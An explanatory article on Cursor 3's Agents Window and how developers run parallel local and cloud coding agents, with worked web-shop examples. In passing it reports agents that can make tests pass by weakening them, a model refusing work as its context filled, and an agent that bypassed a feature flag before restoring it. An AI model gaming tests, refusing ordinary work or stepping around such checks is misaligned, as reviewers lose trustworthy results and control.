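# How Cursor 3 lets developers run and direct parallel coding agents

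## Coding agents, version control and the Cursor editor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI. When it came out in early 2023, it was a text editor with a language model attached, and its users still typed most of their code. In April 2026, two of its founders, Truell and Asif, wrote in *Meet the new Cursor* that most of their code now came from coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools to read files, edit code, run commands and react to the results. The post announced Cursor 3, whose new interface, the Agents Window, shows a list of running agents where the file editor used to be. Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, is often called Cursor too. SpaceX has owned it since August 2026.

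### Anysphere and its editor

Michael Truell, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark were classmates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and started Anysphere in 2022. They admired GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft-owned tool that suggests code as a programmer types, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* that they thought AI coding was too competitive to enter. So they began with software for mechanical engineers, although none of them was a mechanical engineer. Truell, now the chief executive, told Newton in *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding* that this was "a very ill-fitted decision", and after about six months they turned back to programming. Truell says in Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers* that work on Cursor began at the end of 2022.

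Cursor has been a fork of VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, since April 2023. A fork is a copy of a program's source code that another team develops separately. Truell called the original version "hand-rolled" in Lenny's Podcast's *Michael Truell*, an interview from May 2025. The founders wrote most of an editor themselves, including language support, error tracking and a built-in command line, and released it about three months after writing the first line of code. Early users' feedback persuaded them to stop maintaining all of that. Cursor's *0.2.0 · Changelog* (2023) records the switch on 6 April from an editor built around CodeMirror, a ready-made text-editing component, to a fork of VSCodium, a community build of VS Code.

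Anysphere forked VS Code instead of writing an extension, which would have been less work, because Truell expected programming to change so much that the company would need control of the whole application. An extension, he said in the same interview, can change only what the host editor exposes. The fork still let people keep their habits. According to Real Python's *Cursor*, users can import their VS Code settings and install most of its extensions. Truell and Asif present the Agents Window as a further step in the same direction, since this time the company built the interface from scratch.

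Tab, one of the editor's earliest features, predicts the programmer's next edit, whereas ordinary autocomplete finishes the word or line at the cursor. The predicted edit may be a deletion, or a change further down the file or in another file. If a programmer renames a value in one place, Tab can offer the matching change in the next, and pressing the Tab key accepts it. Truell said a prediction has to arrive within 300 milliseconds to be useful.

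A bad suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Anysphere trains the model on users' choices to accept or reject suggestions. In a simplified version, the model scores 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing none. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the average score for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the model should show one only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Anysphere reported in September 2025 that a model trained along these lines made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted less often.

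With Tab, a person is at the keyboard for every edit. The agent, which Cursor's engineers first developed in late 2024, takes on a whole task.

### One bug fix, step by step

For example, a web shop might promise free delivery on orders of $50 or more but charge for delivery when an order comes to exactly $50. The developer types, "Orders of exactly $50 should ship free. Fix this and add a test."

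A language model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness, does that. The harness chooses what text the model receives, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's rival to Cursor's agent. The same cycle would deal with the shop's bug roughly as follows.

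1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the developer's machine and the request itself, and sends it to the model.
2. The model's reply is a tool call: search the project for "delivery". The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back.
3. The search has turned up a file named `shipping.py`, and the next reply asks to read it. It contains the line `if total > 50:`, which leaves out a total of exactly 50.
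4. The model returns an edit that changes `>` to `>=`, along with a new test that puts a $50 order through the checkout. The harness writes both to disk.
5. The model requests a test run. The new test fails, and the error message points to `checkout.py`, where somebody long ago pasted a second copy of the delivery rule.
6. That error is now part of the prompt. The model asks for `checkout.py`, replaces the stray copy with a call to the rule in `shipping.py`, and requests another test run, which passes.
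7. The last reply contains no tool call, only a message to the developer saying what changed. The loop ends there.

Autocomplete has no equivalent of step 5, where the first fix was incomplete and the model could use the failing test's output to produce a better one. For this reason, in Cursor's guide *Best practices for coding with agents*, Robinson advises developers to have the agent write the tests first, check that they fail, and then tell it to make them pass without modifying them. Without that last instruction, the agent could make the tests pass by weakening them.

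Much of an agent's performance depends on how well the harness suits the model. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI's models were trained to edit files with patches, while Anthropic's were trained to replace one string of text with another. Either can use the other's format, but doing so takes extra reasoning and causes more mistakes, so Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on. In late 2024, the harness also had more guardrails, including reports of likely coding errors after every edit and a cap on the number of tool calls in a turn. Cursor has since removed most of them because newer models work without them.

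### Why a long task fills the context window

The bug fix took eight calls to the model. Each call included everything from the earlier ones, because the model does not retain the conversation between calls. The eighth prompt therefore contained the search results, both files, all the edits and both test reports.

Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, counting input and output, that it can handle in one call. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one. As of May 2026, Cursor's documentation listed a default window of 200,000 to 272,000 tokens for most models, and one or two million for some of them in a setting called Max Mode.

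If each step adds 1,000 tokens, eight steps hardly matter, but after 200 steps the prompt alone is 200,000 tokens long and fills a default window. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, reaching about 20 million tokens over the 200 calls. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation because the provider can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged beginning of each prompt, but the whole prompt must still fit in the window.

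Real steps are also much less uniform than that. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Context keeps summarizing at 10-20% of total context window*, a user complained that the window was half full within seconds. One reply attributed this to searches that included folders of installed software; one search returned more than a million characters. Tool descriptions also take up room, even when the task doesn't need the tools. Katz's *Dynamic context discovery* describes a change to Cursor's harness that gives the model little more than the names of external tools and lets it look up the rest. In Cursor's own test, this cut total tokens by 46.9% in runs that called an external tool, though the reduction varied a lot with the number of tools installed.

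When the window fills up, the harness replaces the history with a summary and continues. The summary loses detail. In the shop's case, it might record that the agent had fixed the delivery rule but leave out that `checkout.py` once had its own copy. Cursor keeps the full history in a file the agent can search, which helps if something in the summary prompts the model to look.

Quality can fall well before the context window is full. Heule and Katz use "context rot" to describe how later decisions get worse as failed tool calls pile up in the prompt. They also saw one model start to refuse work as its window filled, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. Robinson advises starting a new conversation for each new task. Apart from speed, this is a reason to use several agents, since each starts with its own window.

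### The same fix in Git

So far the fix is a few changed files on one laptop. Most teams keep their code under version control, usually with a program called Git, and Cursor's methods for running agents side by side depend on it. A repository is a project's files together with their recorded history. Each entry in that history, called a commit, is a snapshot of the files with a short message such as "Free delivery at exactly $50". A branch is a separate line of commits. The shop's live code is on a branch named `main`, and the developer commits the fix to a new branch so that `main` stays unchanged until the fix is ready.

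A diff shows what changed between two versions, line by line. For `shipping.py` it is short:

```
- if total > 50:
+ if total >= 50:
```

To get the change into `main`, the developer opens a pull request (PR), which proposes the change for review before it is merged. Colleagues read the diff and comment, while a server runs the project's automated tests on the branch, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Agents can do the clerical work. Robinson gives a reusable command that has the agent read the diff, write the commit message, commit, upload the branch and open the PR.

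Suppose a colleague raises the free-delivery threshold to $60 on another branch, changing the same line to `if total > 60:`, and that change reaches `main` first. Git can combine edits to different parts of a file automatically, but two different edits to the same line cause a merge conflict. Git stops and writes both versions into the file for somebody to resolve. The shop needs `if total >= 60:`, which is on neither branch, and writing it requires knowing what both people were trying to do. An agent can also attempt to resolve the conflict. Git won't flag the test from step 4, which is in a different file and still expects free delivery at $50, so only the CI run will catch that problem.

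### Two agents in one folder

Git protects committed work, but it doesn't coordinate programs that edit the same folder at the same time. Suppose the developer starts a second agent in the same folder to add discount codes while the first is still working on delivery charges, and both need to edit `checkout.py`. If the first agent reads the file, the second changes it, and the first then writes back a complete new version, the discount work is lost. Git reports no merge conflict because neither agent has committed anything. Editing by string replacement is somewhat safer, since the edit fails if the old text is no longer there.

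Tests cause a subtler problem. The first agent's test run includes the second agent's half-written discount code and fails on it. The error then goes into the first agent's prompt with nothing to show that it came from the other agent's code, so the model may well use its next edit to "repair" code that the other agent is still writing. Cursor therefore gives each agent its own worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same repository.

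Agents in separate folders still share a laptop. Two running copies of the shop may try to use the same network port or test database, test suites running at the same time will slow each other down, and every agent stops when the developer closes the lid. Cloud agents avoid these problems because each runs on its own virtual machine in a data centre.

Supervising several agents is harder than starting them. In the 2025 interview, Truell described two ways of working with AI: write a long specification, let the agent finish and review everything at the end, or specify a little, review a little and repeat. He said the customers who did best mostly worked in small pieces. That is difficult with five agents, because each stops every few minutes with a diff or a question about a task the developer last thought about a while ago. Longer assignments mean fewer interruptions but much bigger diffs.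 When Cursor 3 came out, Truell and Asif wrote that engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents" and jumping between terminals, tools and windows to keep track of them. More agents also produce more diffs to review. Robinson tells developers to read the diffs and warns that generated code can look right while being subtly wrong.

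## From one agent to several, 2025 to March 2026

In early 2025, a developer using Cursor usually ran one agent in the editor and watched it work. By March 2026, agents could work on machines in a data centre, start other agents, test their changes in a browser and begin a task with no developer present. Almost all the figures on how people used them come from Cursor itself.

### Background agents and Cursor 2.0

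Cursor released an early preview of its background agent on 10 May 2025. According to Cursor's *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025), users could run many agents at once, each in its own remote environment, and could send an agent another message or take over from it at any time. Cursor's engineers used them for small corrections, investigations and first drafts of medium-sized pull requests. In June, version 1.0 opened the feature to everyone except people with privacy mode on, which restricts what code Cursor may keep. In *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*, Cursor promised to give them access later.

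Starting an agent soon took less effort. A developer could tag Cursor in a comment on a GitHub pull request or give it a task in Linear, a program teams use to track work. Cursor's *Browser Controls, Plan Mode, and Hooks* also lists a sidebar showing all of a developer's local and remote agents, and notifications for when an agent finished or needed approval for a command.

The remote machines were of limited use. Jonas Nelle, who runs engineering for Cursor's cloud agents with Alexi Robbins, said in Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era*, a podcast interview from March 2026, that they were typically blank. Nobody had installed what the project needed to run, so the agent could read and edit the code but not run it. In the web shop's case, such an agent might have corrected `shipping.py` and opened a pull request without seeing the failed test that led to the second copy of the rule. Nelle said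 Cursor's staff had used the early agents for "little copy changes", meaning changes of wording.

Cursor 2.0 brought parallel agents into the editor on 29 October 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025) reported the launch that day. Cursor 2.0 came with Composer, the company's first coding model for agents. Its new layout was "centered around agents rather than files", according to the announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Cursor 2.0 Arrives with Multi-Agent Interface*, though users could switch back to the classic one.

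In the new version, up to eight agents could work on a single prompt, each in its own copy of the codebase, in a worktree or on a remote machine. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* gives that limit for one prompt, and Cursor stated none for agents on different tasks. Running eight agents on the same prompt could improve the result, but it produced eight attempts at one job, and a team normally merges at most one. Somebody also had to compare the eight diffs. Nelle recalled that four models might each return 700 changed lines, and called the prospect of reviewing them all "horrible".

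The same release renamed background agents "cloud agents". (Cursor itself has a new name too. It became Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

### Subagents

Before version 2.4, a person started every agent. That version let an agent start others, called subagents, to do parts of its task. TestingCatalog's *Cursor 2.4 adds autonomous subagents and image generation* dates the release to 22 January 2026. According to Cursor's *Subagents, Skills, and Image Generation*, the built-in subagents research the codebase, run terminal commands and carry out parallel streams of work. Users can define more, each with its own instructions, tools and model.

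The main benefit of a subagent is that it saves room in the main agent's context window. Suppose the shop's agent needs to find every mention of delivery in the code, which means reading 40 files of 2,000 tokens each. If the agent reads them itself, its prompt grows by 80,000 tokens. A subagent can read them in its own window and return a report of a few hundred tokens. Reading the files still uses as many tokens, and the main agent now depends on the report. If the report leaves out the stray copy of the rule in `checkout.py`, the main agent may never open that file.

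At first, a parent agent had to wait for its subagents to finish. In February, Cursor announced in *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents* that subagents now ran in the background while the parent kept working, and could start subagents of their own. The developer still has only one conversation to follow, because the parent agent divides up the work and collects the results.

Cursor was also trying to get individual agents to handle longer tasks. While its researchers were experimenting with hundreds of agents on projects such as a web browser, the company extended a preview of "long-running agents" to its web app on 12 February for customers on the Ultra, Teams and Enterprise plans. These agents plan first and then work without intervention. Cursor reported that they produced larger and more complete pull requests with "fewer obvious follow-ups", but gave no numbers.

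### How a cloud agent works

Cursor replaced the blank machines on 24 February. In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins announced cloud agents that could run the software they were changing, operate it with a mouse and keyboard, and record the result.

Suppose the shop's developer asks one of them to add discount codes, starting with SAVE10 for 10% off. The steps below follow Cursor's current documentation, *Cloud Agents* and *Cloud Environment Setup*, which includes some refinements from later in 2026.

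1. The developer sends the request from the desktop app, a web browser, a phone, Slack or a GitHub comment. An administrator has already given Cursor permission to read and write to the repository.
2. Cursor starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system (Ubuntu Linux), disk and desktop. Other agents' machines cannot touch its files.
3. The disk already holds a clone of the repository and the shop's dependencies, the outside packages that it needs in order to run. Cursor prepared this disk in advance by cloning the code, running the team's install script and saving the outcome, so the agent doesn't have to install everything again.
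4. A saved disk contains no running programs. Startup commands therefore launch the shop's database and web server.
5. The agent works on its own branch in the usual loop of reading, editing and running tests.
6. It opens the shop in the machine's browser. The harness gives the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with a place to click or something to type. It fills a basket with $52 of goods and enters SAVE10. The price drops to $46.80, and a delivery charge appears.
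7. The agent saves artifacts, which are evidence for the reviewer such as screenshots, a video and logs.
8. It pushes the branch to the repository and opens a pull request with the artifacts attached.

The video would show the developer at once that this customer lost free delivery because of the discount. The code may be doing what the request implied, but the shop's owner might not want that result, and the problem is easy to miss in a diff. An engineer at Cursor told Latent Space that the videos helped most when a request left something out, because she no longer had to download a branch and run it to find a checkbox where she had wanted a toggle. The developer can also take over the machine's desktop and try the shop by hand, or send the agent a correction.

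One agent in Nelle's demonstration worked for half an hour, partly because it tested its changes end to end. The model decides whether a change needs a test, with default instructions to skip very simple wording changes. The developer can also turn testing off.

Some of Cursor's own examples are more demanding than clicking a button. Nelle asked for a clearer error message when a user tries to save a password or key that is too long. Without instructions on how to test this, the agent opened the browser's developer tools, wrote a script that pasted in 5,000 copies of the letter A, pressed save and captured the new message. In another bug, images that a user had removed from a prompt were still sent with it. The agent recorded a video of the bug, then another of the same actions after the fix. The two videos are better evidence than the second alone because they show that the test could detect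 the bug. Nelle said developers could merge such a fix in about 90 seconds.

An artifact can also leave out something important. When an agent added links to the pages of Cursor's plugin marketplace, it bypassed a feature flag, a switch that hides unfinished features, to open the pages locally. Nelle and Robbins report that it restored the flag before pushing the code. The video would have looked just as good if the agent had forgotten to restore the flag. Nelle told Latent Space that a video is an easier place to start than a giant diff, but doesn't replace reviewing the code.

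The cloud machines have a fixed amount of memory and processing power, which only Enterprise customers can ask Cursor to raise. In March 2026, Cursor did not let cloud agents start other cloud agents, though subagents could already start subagents. Later that year it added the `/in-cloud` command, which gives a subagent its own cloud machine and branch.

### Truell's "third era"

Truell explained Cursor's purpose for the February release that week in *The third era of AI software development*, which divides AI coding into three periods. In the first, Tab completed repetitive edits. In the second, developers directed synchronous agents through a series of prompts and replies. Truell expected cloud agents that work for hours with little direction to take over next, and predicted that they would do "the vast majority" of development work within a year.

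He argues that synchronous agents need the developer at every step and compete for one computer's resources, so it is only practical to work with "a few at a time". The essay gives no measurement to support this. In its description of a talk by Nelle and Robbins, Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026) puts the limit for local agents at one or two tasks.

A rough calculation shows where such a limit comes from. If each agent works for *w* minutes and then needs *r* minutes of the developer's attention, one developer can keep about 1 + *w*/*r* agents busy. With six minutes of work and three of attention, that is three agents. With an hour of work and ten minutes of attention, it is seven. But if an hour's work takes half an hour to review, the number falls back to three.

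Truell writes that cloud agents remove both constraints. They do remove the competition for the laptop, but longer runs ease the demand on the developer's attention only if review time grows more slowly than the work. His argument therefore relies heavily on artifacts, which he says let a developer judge the output without reconstructing each session. He describes agents returning with logs, videos and previews "rather than diffs", which goes further than Nelle's advice to treat the video as a starting point.

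#### What the usage figures count

According to Truell, Cursor had about 2.5 Tab users for every agent user in March 2025. By the time of the essay, it had two agent users for every Tab user. These ratios mean that at most about 40% of users used agents in March 2025, and that at most half still used Tab by the time of the essay, which roughly fits his statement that most "never touch the tab key".

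These are large changes, but somebody who runs one agent in the editor and watches every step counts as an agent user. The ratio is good evidence that Cursor's users moved from Tab to agents, but it doesn't show whether they run several at once or use the cloud. Latent Space missed this distinction when it introduced its interview by saying that cloud agents had overtaken the editor. The two groups of users are also made up of different people, so newcomers who chose Cursor for its agents would shift the ratio even if nobody else changed their habits. The figures also leave out programmers who use other tools or none.

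Only one of Truell's figures is directly about cloud agents, which created 35% of the pull requests that Cursor merged internally. Hogan and Saripalli later wrote in *How we set up our cloud agent environment* that this share had risen from roughly one in ten in December to more than half. So Cursor's engineers use cloud agents heavily for code they ship.

It is harder to tell how much work this saved them, because a pull request that rewords a label counts the same as one that adds a whole feature. Many small changes would therefore raise the share. The count also leaves out attempts that nobody merged and the time people spent writing requests, sending corrections and reviewing. The other 65% includes code from local agents, so people did not type all of it by hand.

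Cursor's codebase is also unusually well prepared for agents. Most of its developers work on Macs, so Hogan and Saripalli first had to adapt their scripts to Linux. Agents were still bad at running the code, and written instructions helped only "on the margins", because the commands were too convoluted. Agents could run the code reliably only after the engineers built a command-line tool, anydev, that starts all the services and restarts any that fail. Cursor now advertises a guided setup that takes less than ten minutes, but a large codebase with similar problems would presumably need some of the same work.

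The share is far lower outside the company. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding tools on GitHub, attributed 21 of 1,805 recent public pull requests (1.2%) to Cursor in samples that ran to the end of October 2026. This isn't a fair test of Truell's prediction, because most people on GitHub may not use Cursor and the tally misses pull requests that developers open under their own names from the editor. But it does show that one company's 35% is weak evidence about programming in general.

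#### When the environment breaks

Truell also warns that a flaky test or broken environment that one developer can work around becomes, at industrial scale, "a failure that interrupts every agent run". A flaky test sometimes fails even though nothing is wrong with the code. If a test does this once in 50 runs and each agent runs it ten times, an agent has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of getting at least one false failure. A developer who knows the test would run it again, but among 20 agents, three or four would have the failure added to their prompts, and any of them might try to fix code that works.

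A broken environment is worse, because all the agents start from the same saved disk. In a forum thread titled *Terrible cloud agent experience*, Cursor told a user that changes to the setup files did not always trigger a rebuild of that disk. Agents could then keep starting from an outdated disk, and the suggested workaround was to create a new environment under a different name.

In May 2026, Cursor changed its cloud agents so that when setup fails, they start from a basic disk image with a clear warning instead of stopping at once, according to its *Development environments for cloud agents*. The agents keep running but may lack the dependencies they need to test anything, as on the blank machines of 2025. The current documentation describes a better safeguard for saved disks. If a new one fails to build, agents continue to use the last one that worked.

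### Automations

In March 2026, Cursor introduced automations, which start cloud agents on a schedule or in response to an event. The event can be a Slack message, a new task in Linear, a merged pull request, an alert from the incident service PagerDuty or a signal from a team's own software. *Build agents that run automatically*, by Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma, explains that the agent starts in a cloud sandbox, follows instructions the team wrote in advance and checks its own output. The agent can also save notes for later runs.

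Cursor presents automations as a way to help review, monitoring and maintenance catch up with the much larger amount of code that engineers were producing with agents. One of its automations looks for security holes after each change reaches `main`. Running at that point allows a longer check without delaying the pull request, but any vulnerability it finds is already in the main code. Another responds to PagerDuty alerts by searching the logs and recent changes, then sends the engineers on duty a proposed fix. The company says this has "significantly reduced" its response time, but gives no figure. A third writes tests every morning for recently merged code that lacks them.

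The automation that most affects code review assigns a risk rating to every pull request. It approves low-risk ones itself and assigns up to two human reviewers to the rest. It records its decisions in a database so that engineers can audit them. Cloud agents were writing a third of the merged pull requests, so one agent could now write a small change and another could approve it before anyone had read the code.

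Pertschuk and colleagues also wrote that the agents behind automations use their own computers to build, test and demonstrate their work. But Cursor's changelog later listed computer use for automations as a new feature, so in March these agents probably had to rely on tests and other commands.

Faults are also easier to miss when nobody starts the agent. In *Cursor automations stopped running on hourly schedule*, a post on the company's forum, varunt reported that an hourly automation had stopped running, although daily ones still ran. Cursor's staff found that the schedule was working, but the system had blocked every scheduled run since about 20 March because it wrongly listed an earlier agent as still active and had a rule against duplicates. Automations made up 95% of varunt's work with Cursor.

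## The Agents Window of April 2026 and how a developer uses it

Cursor's agents had changed a great deal by March 2026, but the desktop app was still a modified VS Code, designed for people editing files. Cursor 3 came out on 2 April. The WIRED report *Cursor Launches a New AI Agent Experience* (Zeff, 2026) describes the new window, code-named Glass, as Cursor's response to Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that had become popular with millions of developers. Those two companies were now Cursor's most direct rivals, and they also supplied models that it ran.

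Jonas Nelle of Cursor told WIRED that much of the product behind the company's success was "not as important going forward anymore". According to Claw Times, Nelle said the new window suited people who mostly talk to agents, check their progress and review the results.

That month, InfoQ (2026) distinguished the main products by where developers used the agent. Claude Code ran in a terminal, GitHub Copilot's agent worked inside the editor, and Cursor had built a separate interface with the editor as a fallback. The distinction blurred in May, when GitHub (2026) added a preview of an agent-first window, also called the Agents window, to the stable version of VS Code.

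To try Cursor's version, a developer upgraded, pressed Cmd+Shift+P and typed "Agents Window". Administrators of Enterprise accounts could hold it back for the first two weeks, according to a copy of Cursor's documentation that Tech Dev Notes saved in June. Their settings page still listed it under the confusing name Glass. One customer who couldn't find the window asked in the announcement thread on Cursor's forum whether it needed macOS Tahoe, whose look Apple calls Liquid Glass.

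### Around the window

The Agents Window has a list of agents on the left, the current conversation in the middle, and a panel on the right for files, diffs, a terminal or a web browser. The developer uses the prompt box at the bottom to describe a task, pick a model and choose whether the agent will run in the project's own folder, in a worktree, in the cloud or on another machine over SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote computer.

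At first, a new agent usually started from whatever branch the developer was on, so it was easy to launch one on the wrong branch. Version 3.1 let developers choose the branch first, according to Cursor's release notes, *Tiled Layout and Upgraded Voice Input in the Agents Window*. Messages sent to a busy agent wait in a queue, but since version 3.2 the `/multitask` command has passed them to subagents instead, according to Cursor's *Multitask, Worktrees, and Multi-root Workspaces*. Developers can also dictate, and since 6 November they have been able to hold a spoken conversation with an agent while it works, according to Releasebot's *Cursor Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Cursor's announcements.

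The sidebar lists every agent, local or cloud, including those started from the web, a phone, Slack, GitHub or Linear. If a colleague reports a bug in Slack and tags Cursor, the resulting agent appears in the same list as the developer's own. The list groups agents by project. The demonstration on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, sorts them into "In Progress" and "Ready for Review".

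An orange dot marks an agent that needs an answer. In November, a user reported on Cursor's forum that the dot stayed on after a chat had finished. The bug is small, but a developer running several agents relies on the dot to know where to look next. In the title of an October thread on the same forum, another user complained that, with six agents, the slow part was noticing which one had stopped.

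Cursor 3.0 also added Agent Tabs to the old editor, so that users could view several conversations side by side or in a grid. The Agents Window couldn't do this at launch, although its purpose was to run many agents. Version 3.1 gave it a tiled layout with one agent in each pane. Developers can use the editor and the Agents Window at the same time, and can open any number of editor windows but only one Agents Window.

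### From a diff to a merged pull request

In the editor, a developer accepts or rejects an agent's edits one at a time. In the Agents Window, the developer works with whole files and can stage a file (mark its changes for the next commit), unstage it, or revert it. Cursor's staff explained this in a forum thread from May, *When using 'Agents Window', should Approve/Undo diffs be visible and actionable*, and told users who wanted to approve each change to use the editor. Both windows have checkpoints for rolling back an agent's work.

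The difference matters when an agent gets most of a file right. Suppose it makes four good edits to `checkout.py` and one bad one. In the editor, the developer can reject the bad edit and keep the others. In the Agents Window, reverting the file would undo all five edits, so the developer has to correct the line by hand or ask the agent to do it. Version 3.1 made correcting by hand easier by letting the developer jump from a line in the diff to the same line in the file.

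After that, the developer commits the changes and opens a pull request without leaving the window. Version 3.3 added the rest of the review to it. Cursor's *PR Review, Build Plan in Parallel, and Split PRs* lists separate tabs for reviewers' comments, commits, and changes, with a file tree for navigating large pull requests. If a conversation has produced several unrelated changes, Cursor can propose how to split them into separate pull requests. It takes a backup first and waits for the developer to approve the split.

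### Design Mode

Changes to a page's appearance are tedious to describe in words. "Make the grey text under the second price a bit smaller" could easily lead an agent to change the wrong element. In Design Mode, the developer opens the running app in the window's built-in browser, clicks the text and types "smaller".

The harness turns the click into text and a picture that the model can use. According to Cursor's current *Design Mode* documentation, the agent receives the element's tag, identifiers and attributes, its size and position, and the first 200 characters of its visible text. It also gets six style properties, such as colour and font size, and a cropped screenshot. If the shop uses React, Vue or Svelte, common frameworks for building web pages, the agent receives the component's name too. The name may be the most useful item, because if the grey text belongs to a component called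 `DeliveryNotice`, the agent can search the code for that name and go straight to the right file.

Margins and padding are not among the six properties, so the agent has to rely more on the screenshot and the code when a developer complains about spacing. The agent also can't tell from a click how widely a change should apply. If the checkout and the basket both use `DeliveryNotice`, making the text smaller on one page will shrink it on the other, unless the developer asks for something else or the agent notices.

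A developer can select two elements at once and ask the agent to make one match the other, draw on the page, or edit its text directly. Each note normally goes to the agent as soon as the developer sends it, and the developer can write the next while the agent works on the last. With the Batch edits setting on, the notes collect on the page as numbered pins and go to the agent together as one message. The April release, version 3.0, had element and area selection, but the present Annotate button needs version 3.24.18 or later.

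The browser had bugs at first. Users in the forum thread *Cursor 3.0 Agentic IDE* complained that pages didn't refresh after a change, logins weren't saved, and Stripe payment forms accepted input only when the browser's developer console was open. Cursor's staff suspected that the browser's handling of pop-up dialogs caused the Stripe problem. For a developer building an online shop, that bug would mean testing the checkout in another browser.

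### Handoff between the laptop and the cloud

According to Truell and Asif, a developer moves a cloud agent to the laptop to edit and try its code there, and moves a local agent to the cloud so that it keeps running after the laptop is closed.

Handoff is meant to move the conversation along with the branch. With Git alone, the developer could fetch the cloud agent's branch and start a new local agent on it, but the new agent wouldn't have the earlier conversation, including what the developer asked for, which approaches failed, and why the first agent chose the one it did. A model retains nothing between calls, so the harness can continue from the saved conversation on another machine if the files are there. Running programs and the contents of a local database presumably don't transfer, because a cloud machine starts from its own saved disk. An agent that tested the shop against a customer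 record on the laptop may therefore not find that record in the cloud.

Moving an agent to the cloud was more dependable than bringing one back. In June, a user reported in *Cloud-origin agents have no "Move to → Machine" option in Agents Window* that an agent started from Linear had no menu entry for moving it to the laptop. Dean, replying for Cursor, called this a known limitation. The entry appeared only if the window already contained a local agent for the same repository, because the program used that agent to work out where to put the files. This condition was not in the launch post. The user confirmed that starting any local agent in the repository solved the problem. Dean added that nobody was actively building a more general solution.

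Cursor has since removed some of the need for handoff. Since August, developers have been able to view an app running on a cloud agent's machine in their own browser, where Design Mode also works. Since October, they have been able to use an iPhone app to read and answer the agents on their computers. Those agents still run on the computer, so it has to stay on and online. The setting that keeps it awake works only with the power connected and the lid open, so a developer who wants to close the laptop still has to send the agent to the cloud.

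### A fictional example with three agents

Suppose the web shop's accountant wants a spreadsheet of each month's orders. The job has three parts: producing the spreadsheet, adding a button for it, and creating enough test orders to check the result. One agent could do all three, but because they involve different files, the developer writes a separate prompt for each.

- To a local agent in its own worktree: "Add a route, `/admin/orders/export`, that takes two dates and returns the orders between them as a CSV file. Only administrators may use it. Add tests."
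- To a cloud agent: "Add two date fields and an Export button to the admin orders page. The button should call `/admin/orders/export`. Another agent is writing that route, so use a stand-in for now. Record a video."
- To a second cloud agent: "Write a script that fills the test database with ten orders a day for the whole of this year, at different times of day. Include some discounts and refunds. Don't change the shop's code."

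The first two prompts both include the route's address. Without it, each agent would have made up its own, and the button would have called a page that didn't exist.

The export agent's dot soon turns orange. The agent has found refunded orders in the database and asks whether to leave them out. The developer thinks the accountant will need them and tells the agent to include them in the file, with a column that marks them as refunded.

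The data agent finishes first. Its pull request contains one new file and a log showing that the script created 3,650 orders. The developer reads the script in the Changes tab and sees that nothing stops someone from running it on the live shop by mistake. The log could not show this problem because the script did what the prompt asked. The developer sends a correction, the agent adds a check that stops the script from running on any database except the test one, and the developer merges the pull request.

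Next, the page agent returns its video, which appears to show someone picking two dates, clicking Export and receiving a file. The button works but looks nothing like the Print button beside it. The developer moves this agent to the laptop, which is possible because the export agent is already running locally in the same repository. In the built-in browser, the developer selects both buttons in Design Mode and types, "Make Export match Print."

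By now the export agent has finished, and all its tests pass. The developer has it bring the new script into its branch from `main`, fills the test database, and requests the orders from 1 to 31 March. At ten orders a day there should be 310 rows. The file has 300. All ten missing orders are from 31 March, because the code treats the second date as midnight at the start of that day. The agent's own tests used orders from the middle of a month and never came near the boundary. When the developer points this out, the agent adds a test for an order on the last evening and changes one line:

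```
- if first <= order.time <= last:
+ if first <= order.time < last + timedelta(days=1):
```

The developer reads the diff, waits for the CI run to pass, and merges the branch.

The page agent's work comes last because its button still calls the stand-in. The agent's video would have looked the same even if the real export had been broken. The developer tells the agent to update from `main` and remove the stand-in, then clicks the button, opens the file and finds 310 rows. The developer merges the third pull request only after this check.

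The agents did much of their work at the same time, but the developer checked and merged it one piece at a time, in an order that depended on how the pieces fitted together. After the three prompts, the work took six more messages: one answer, three corrections and two instructions to bring in changes from `main`. With version 3.3 or later, the developer could instead write a single plan and click "Build in Parallel". Cursor then finds the independent parts, gives them to subagents and keeps dependent steps in order. This would save some of the work of dividing up the task, but the developer would still have to check the results, including by counting the rows.

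### Users who liked it, and users who didn't

Cursor's announcement thread ran for nearly two months before staff asked people to start new threads. Complaints outnumber praise, but satisfied users have less reason to post, so the thread is better evidence of what went wrong than of how many users were bothered by it.

Those who liked the window tended to have several projects open and to write little code by hand. One user in the *Cursor 3* thread acknowledged that the general mood was negative but preferred the new diff viewer, the extra room for the browser and the easier handling of cloud agents. They thought the window would suit people who mainly review output and direct agents, but that everybody else would suffer. Another user there found it much less annoying than keeping three editors open, though they didn't want to learn two applications with different features. A third said agents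 wrote 99% of their code and wondered whether they still needed an editor.

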